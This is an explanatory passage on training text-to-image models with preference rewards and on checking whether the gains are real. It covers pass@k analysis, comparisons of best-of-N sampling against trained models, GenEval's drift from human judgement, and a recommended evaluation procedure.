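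The benefit of the constraints also depends on the prompts. On 791 generally simpler prompts from another benchmark, the constraints raised FLUX.2's win rate only from 55.6% to 56.3%.

The preference model improved with more votes, but most of the gain came from the first 100,000. When the team repeated the FLUX.2 training with earlier versions of the preference model, the win rate was 54% after 10,000 votes, 61% after both 100,000 and 500,000, and 64% after the full set. Aouad and colleagues found similar diminishing returns for language models. The results with PickScore suggest that a team without millions of votes can still benefit from the rest of the method.

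The vetoes didn't raise the overall win rate, but they changed where the model won and lost. Following the prompt and clean text accounted for a larger share of the wins of the model with vetoes, while the model without them won more often on composition and style. The model with vetoes clearly lost on 234 prompts and the model without them on 204, but only 92 prompts were in both groups.

Because of this difference, the team combined the two models by averaging their LoRA weights, which required no further training and produced the highest win rates. Averaging two checkpoints from the same run gave lower win rates, 64% with Arena's preference model and 56% with PickScore, so most of the benefit seems to come from combining different rewards. The larger gain with PickScore is stronger evidence for this than the gain with Arena's model, where the improvement from 64% to 66% is within the margin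 of error.

Researchers call such an average a model soup, after a 2022 paper on fine-tuned models. Language-model researchers have also applied the technique to reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes earlier work in which averaging the weights of reward models trained under different conditions made scoring more reliable on unfamiliar outputs.

Averaging models doesn't always help. Ba and colleagues averaged four models, each trained on a single scorer. The averaged model improved all four scores at once in 11% of cases, compared with 13% for a model trained on an equal-weight sum of the scores. Arena's two models were each trained on a balanced reward, which may explain why their average worked better.

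### Live votes and remaining gaps

The strongest evidence comes from Arena's leaderboard, where people compared the trained models with many others in blind tests. FLUX.2 rose from 1,133 to 1,190 points after the first round of training, and the averaged model reached 1,202. On the usual Elo scale, the total gain of 69 points corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the base model. The scores have margins of error of 13 or 14 points, so the total gain is clear, but the last 12 points could be due to chance. Ideogram 4 gained about 20 points, enough to put it ahead of every open model on the leaderboard.

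These voters resemble the people whose choices trained the preference model. The test therefore shows that the method pleases Arena's users, but it is weaker evidence about people with other tastes or professional needs.

The comparisons between rewards are less certain than the live result. The team trained each version with one random seed, so some of the smaller differences could come from chance in training. It also chose the best of five checkpoints on the same 1,000 prompts it used to report the win rates, so all the win rates are slightly too high. Nobody checked the questions about requested content by hand.

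The detectors cover only exploits that someone has already noticed. Once garbled text no longer raises the reward, the model may learn another exploit, so each new round needs another audit. On Ideogram 4, the team saw no clear exploits after the first round and added no detectors.

The parts of Arena's reward may also share the same errors, because Qwen3.6-27B underlies the preference model, answers both checklists and runs the detectors. It could misjudge the same picture in all of these roles, so it would be safer for teams that copy the method to use a different VLM for at least one of them.

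## Checking that the gain is real

The training reward can rise without the pictures becoming more accurate. Suppose an object detector passes 62% of the base model's pictures, 60% because they are correct and 2% because they contain a shape that it mistakes for the requested object. Training makes both kinds of picture more likely. If 95% of pictures pass after training, that figure alone doesn't show how much of the increase comes from correct pictures.

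A second scorer helps only where its mistakes differ from the first one's. Another detector trained on similar photographs may misclassify the same shape, and a second preference model can share the first one's biases. A convincing check therefore needs a different kind of scorer and, at some point, human raters.

A fair comparison also has to account for how many tries the base model needs to match one picture from the trained model, because someone who dislikes a picture can generate another.

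### Counting tries with pass@k

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k images generated for a prompt is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. For higher k, pass@k is the accuracy you would get if you could always pick out a correct image when there is one.

To estimate it for a prompt, researchers draw n images, count the m correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

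where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k images from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct image. If 2 of 32 images are correct, for example, pass@8 is 1 − C(30, 8)/C(32, 8) = 44%. A simpler method would treat 2/32 as the true success rate and calculate 1 − (1 − 2/32)⁸ = 40%, but this gives results that are too low on average. The first formula is unbiased, so its errors cancel out over many repetitions.

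The calculation has to be done for each prompt and then averaged, because an average success rate doesn't show how the successes are distributed. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium succeeds in 16% of its attempts at GenEval's position prompts, such as "a cup left of an umbrella", but solves only 69 of the 100 prompts in 32 tries. It succeeds in 23% of its attempts on those 69 prompts and in none on the other 31. If the rate were 16% on every prompt, 32 independent tries would include at least one success 1 − 0.84³² = 99.6% of the time.

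### More reliable, or newly able

Zhang and Liu used this measure to test what Flow-GRPO added to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They generated 32 images for each of GenEval's 553 prompts, using the same seeds for both models. None of the prompts appears in Flow-GRPO's training set. An image counted as correct only if it contained exactly the requested number of each object. GenEval's own rule usually accepts extra objects, so their scores are lower than the published 0.63 and 0.95.

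| Skill | Base model, 1 image | Base model, 32 images | Trained model, 1 image | Trained model, 32 images | Base images needed to match one trained image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 4 |
| Two objects | 50% | 99% | 95% | 99% | 10 |
| Counting | 55% | 99% | 94% | 100% | 8 |
| Colours | 71% | 96% | 89% | 97% | 5 |
| Position | 16% | 69% | 94% | 100% | More than 128 |
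| Matching colours to objects | 37% | 90% | 79% | 98% | 8 |
| All prompts | 51% | 92% | 91% | 99% | 31 |

On the first four skills, one image from the trained model does as well as the best of 4 to 10 images from the base model. The base model could already solve almost all of these prompts within 32 tries, so training mainly made it succeed more often. Zhang and Liu call this sharpening. Using the same detector to choose the best of 8 base model images would recover 90% of the gain on all skills other than position.

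Position is different because even with 128 images per prompt, the base model solves only 89% of the position prompts, while a single image from the trained model is correct 94% of the time. The trained model solves all 31 prompts that the base model had failed 32 times, and 93% of its images for those prompts are correct. Zhang and Liu call this unlocking. Averaged over the whole benchmark, it takes 31 images from the base model to match one from the trained model, but that figure is not accurate for any individual skill.

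The base model's errors on these 31 prompts are mostly in the layout. For "a dog right of a tie", it usually draws a dog wearing a tie. The detector found both objects in 30 of 32 images, but never in the requested arrangement. Over 128 images for each of the 31 prompts, the base model drew both objects 28% of the time and arranged them correctly in 5% of those cases. The trained model arranged them correctly in 98%.

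If training had only made rare successes more common, prompts that started with more successes should have ended with higher success rates. This was true for five of the six skills, where final rates ranged from 31% for prompts the base model never solved to 97% for those it solved most often. But position prompts ended above 90% regardless of their starting rate. Zhang and Liu suggest that position prompts fail for the same reason, that the model tends to ignore the position word, so training on successes from some of them changes weights that all of them use. This would explain how Flow-GRPO could solve new prompts even though it can't widen its own search noise. However, position prompts also made up 41% of the training samples, and the base model left little room for new successes on four of the other skills.

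In a smaller training run, the model became more reliable before it made much progress on prompts it had been unable to solve. Zhang and Liu trained it on position prompts only and left out 20 of the 80 object classes. After 26,000 images, one image from the trained model did as well as two or three from the base model, but the unsolved prompts had barely improved. After 78,000 images, the model succeeded on previously unsolved prompts 45% of the time when training had included both objects, and 14% of the time when it had included neither. An early rise in the reward is therefore poor evidence of a new skill. The run used one random seed, so the exact timing may not repeat.

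### The purple bear

All these verdicts come from the detector that supplied the training reward, so they can overstate a gain. For the prompt "a purple bear", the base model draws a purple toy. The detector classifies it as a teddy bear, which is a separate category, so every image fails. The Flow-GRPO model trained with a KL penalty still draws the toy and scores 0 out of 32, while a model trained without the penalty draws an animal and scores 32 out of 32. Many users would have been happy with the toy, so most of this gain is agreement with the detector.

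The two trained models score about the same over the whole benchmark, with 92% correct without the penalty and 91% with it. But the model without the penalty puts everything on the same pale background and draws nearly the same composition from every seed. It also scores more than 10 percentage points below the base model on ten prompts, while the model with the penalty does so on one. On "a cow and a horse", the base model succeeded in 9 of 32 images, the model with the penalty in 30, and the model without it in 3.

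### One trained image against sixteen others

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) tested the same Flow-GRPO model with new prompts, new judges and people. Of the 398 prompts, 258 combined familiar objects in harder ways, such as "three books and four bottles". The other 140 used everyday objects that the reward's detector can't recognize. One automatic judge was a VLM that answered separate questions about each part of the prompt. The other applied GenEval's rules to the output of a different object detector. An image counted as correct only if both judges passed it.

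By this standard, 41.2% of the base model's images and 68.0% of the trained model's images were correct. The gain was almost as large on the unfamiliar objects, where accuracy rose from 67.1% to 92.8%. This is good evidence that the model learned more than how to score well on its own detector.

The main test compared one image from the trained model with the best of 16 from the base model. A third model, the VLM InternVL3.5-8B, picked the best by answering one yes/no question about each image. Bhatnagar fixed the choice of VLM, the number of images and the test in a time-stamped plan before generating any test images, and even chose the guidance weight that suited the base model best. The picked image was correct for 58.8% of prompts, 9.3 percentage points (calculated before rounding) below the trained model's single image.

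The two judges disagreed when used separately, so people then labelled one picked image and one trained image for every prompt, without knowing which model had drawn them. The first, third, fourth and fifth rows below cover the same images:

| Judged by | Best of 16 base images | One trained image | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, first check | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 |
| People, second check with new images | 71.1% | 77.6% | −6.5 |
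| Both automatic judges | 58.0% | 68.1% | −10.1 |
| Detector judge alone | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 |
| VLM judge alone | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 |

People also judged the trained model to be better, but by only about half as much as the detector judge's scores indicated. The VLM judge's scores showed no difference.

#### Why the judges disagree

The detector judge passed 90% of the trained model's correct images but only 79% of the correct images picked from the base model. Its errors mostly involved colour, where it used the same classifier as the training reward. Replacing that classifier didn't fully remove the imbalance.

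The VLM judge passed 95% of the correct images from both models, but it also passed 35% of the wrong images from the base model and 19% of those from the trained model. A VLM had picked each base-model image from a set of 16, so the wrong ones tended to have mistakes that VLMs miss.

Errors like these can create a gap where none exists. Suppose 70% of the images from each source are truly correct. With the error rates Bhatnagar measured, the detector judge would put the trained model 6 points ahead, and the VLM judge would put it 5 points behind.

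GenEval's official code has the same problem as the detector judge. On the prompts with familiar objects, the code and the training reward passed 81% to 86% of the correct images from the trained model but only 56% to 70% of the correct picked images.

#### Where the trained model is ahead

The human labels also support the split between position and the other skills. On the 79 prompts that asked for a position, the best of 16 images from the base model scored 37 points lower than a single image from the trained model. On the other 319 prompts, it scored 2 points higher, which is within the margin of error.

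A better picker wouldn't solve the position problem, because often none of the base model's images is correct. When people looked through up to 8 base images per position prompt, they found a correct one for 52% of the prompts, while 92% of single images from the trained model were correct. On the other prompts, about 3 base images were enough to match one trained image. These figures may favour the base model slightly, because the same person judged its images for each prompt one after another.

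Swapping models partway through generation suggests that the trained model's advantage lies in the layout. On 33 prompts with large gains, Bhatnagar used the trained model for the first 8 of 40 denoising steps and the base model for the rest. This preserved 89% of the gain, compared with 30% when the order was reversed.

The base model almost never solved some prompts. With up to 128 tries each, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the base model did not, while only 3 were solved by the base model and not the trained one. After 1,024 tries, the base model had solved 10 of those 20. Most of the other 10 combined a position with unusual colours, such as "a green laptop left of a pink pizza".

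### What the extra images cost

Drawing one image takes 1.75 seconds on an A100, a data-centre GPU, with either model. Drawing and scoring 16 takes 28.7 seconds, or 16.4 times as long. Training costs nothing per image but has to be paid for in advance. For each 1,000 GPU-hours of training, the break-even point is

1,000 × 3,600 seconds / (28.7 − 1.75) ≈ 134,000 prompts

The owner of the Flow-GRPO code says training takes about 2,000 GPU-hours, so the model must handle roughly 267,000 prompts before the training saves compute overall. A newer method reportedly reaches the same GenEval score after 90 hours on a faster GPU, and Bhatnagar estimates that it would save compute overall after about 36,000 prompts.

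Best-of-16 can use less compute than this. Stopping all 16 images at step 16 of 40 and finishing only the two most promising matched the full method with 53% of the compute, which would roughly double the break-even numbers. But Bhatnagar found this setting after seeing the test results, and the setting chosen in advance lost 7.2 points.

A small service, or one whose users rarely specify positions, may therefore do better with the base model and a picker. A large service whose users often ask for particular layouts has good reason to train. Sampling suits lettering because the text reader that supplies the reward also works well as a picker. According to the VLM judge, the reader's pick from 5.6 base images matched one image from the Flow-GRPO model trained on lettering.

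### Harder prompts

The gain can shrink on prompts that differ more from the training set. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (Wang and Ying, 2026) tested the released Flow-GRPO model on GenEval 2, a harder successor to GenEval. Training raised the average GenEval 2 score for one image from 0.18 to 0.24, a much smaller gain than on GenEval.

Wang and Ying then generated more images per prompt with both the base model and the trained one, and used the benchmark's score to pick the best. The base model caught up at about 32 images, and at 128 it scored 0.685 to the trained model's 0.666. The best of N images falls, on average, at the fraction N/(N + 1) of a prompt's score distribution, which is the midpoint for one image and above the 99th percentile for 128. They found that training had improved typical images but made the rare best ones worse.

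The loss can be avoided by changing the advantage so that it also rewards images for raising the best score in a group. A model trained this way scored 0.23 with one image and 0.70 with 128, ahead of the base model both times. The loss also doesn't occur on every task. In the paper's tests, the gain in lettering shrank with more images but stayed positive, and the gain in preference scores hardly changed.

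These results don't contradict Bhatnagar's, because a picker that uses the evaluation score isn't available for most real requests. The results also depend on the prompts. When both models generated 32 images for Bhatnagar's prompts and a perfect picker chose among them, the trained model still led by 11.8 points.

### How GenEval drifted from human judgement

GenEval was reasonably accurate when it came out in 2023, matching human judgments on 83% of images from the systems of the time. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang et al., 2025) checked it again on images from eight models released between 2022 and 2025. Three people judged each image, for a total of 23,226 annotations.

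| Image model | GenEval's score | Score from people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval scores were within about 3 points of human ratings for the two oldest models but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. GenEval also scored Qwen-Image 6 points above Gemini, although people rated Gemini slightly higher. Papers often report improvements of only 2 or 3 points on this benchmark.

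This happens because the images changed while the detector stayed the same. The detector was trained on COCO, a collection of ordinary photographs that usually show dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them. When a newer model draws a dining table differently, the detector may mistake it for a bench. The position rule has a different flaw. It rejects images in which the two objects overlap too much, so it would probably fail a correct picture of a suitcase under a table.

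*EPIC* (2026), which describes a method for steering image generation, reports the same problem. Of 227 images that GenEval had failed, the language model GPT-5.5 judged that 190 met the requirements. This is weaker evidence than the human study because GPT-5.5 can be wrong and the check covered only failed images.

Drift makes it risky to compare a model trained on GenEval's detector with one that wasn't. Flow-GRPO scored higher than GPT-4o, but training may have taught the model to draw objects the way the detector recognises best, while GPT-4o probably lost points for correct pictures that the detector marked as wrong. When a language model first expanded the prompts, people judged four recent models to be at least 94.8% correct, so GenEval also has little room left to separate the best models.

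Replacing the detector with a VLM doesn't permanently solve the problem. Kamath and colleagues tested VQAScore with three VLMs released at different times. Each agreed well with human judgments of images from older generators, but less well on images from generators released after the VLM. Asking a separate question about each object, attribute and relation reduced this decline. GenEval 2 uses that method on 800 prompts, each containing three to ten of these elements. The best generator in the human study got every element right for only 35.8% of the prompts it was tested on.

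### A checking procedure

The studies above suggest the following procedure for a team that has just finished training.

1. Write the test prompts after checking what the training set contains. They should include new combinations, objects that the reward's detector doesn't know, and ordinary user requests that have nothing to do with the reward. Choose the sample size, the main comparison and any picker before generating the test images, because it is easy to find a favourable setting afterwards.

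2. Generate at least 32 images per prompt from the base and trained models, using the same seeds. Tune the base model's guidance on separate prompts, since a badly configured base model makes any training look useful. Then calculate pass@1 and pass@k, along with the accuracy of the best image that a practical picker can find.

3. Use automatic judges that are unlike both the reward and the picker. After training on a detector, a second detector isn't enough. Label a few hundred images by hand and check that each judge passes about the same share of correct images from both models, and about the same share of wrong ones. If it doesn't, its errors could account for the difference between the models.

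4. Have people compare the models without knowing which one drew each image. One person should judge both images for a prompt, so that a strict or lenient judge affects the two models equally, and a second person should repeat part of the work. Bhatnagar's labellers marked short statements such as "the laptop is green" as true or false, and on 100 images that two of them labelled in the first check, they agreed on 98. A separate question should cover whether the objects are well formed, because a picture can match its prompt and still have a sixth finger. With 398 prompts the margin of error was about 5 points, so halving it would take around 1,600. A pilot with 80 prompts was too small to show the gap. Few teams can collect live votes from the public, as Arena did, but several hundred blind comparisons are affordable.

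5. Look at many seeds for the same prompt, and measure variety among the correct images as well as among all of them. A model that stops making mistakes will lose some variety for that reason alone. In Zhang and Liu's test, the average distance between images fell by 33% overall and by 29% among correct images, so most of the loss was real. Bhatnagar found that 32 trained images amounted to about 3.1 clearly different pictures, against 4.3 for the base model.

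6. Report the results by skill. For each one, Zhang and Liu recommend giving the number of base images that match one trained image and the number of previously unsolved prompts that the trained model now solves, both for objects it trained on and for new ones. An overall average depends heavily on how many of the prompts ask for a position.
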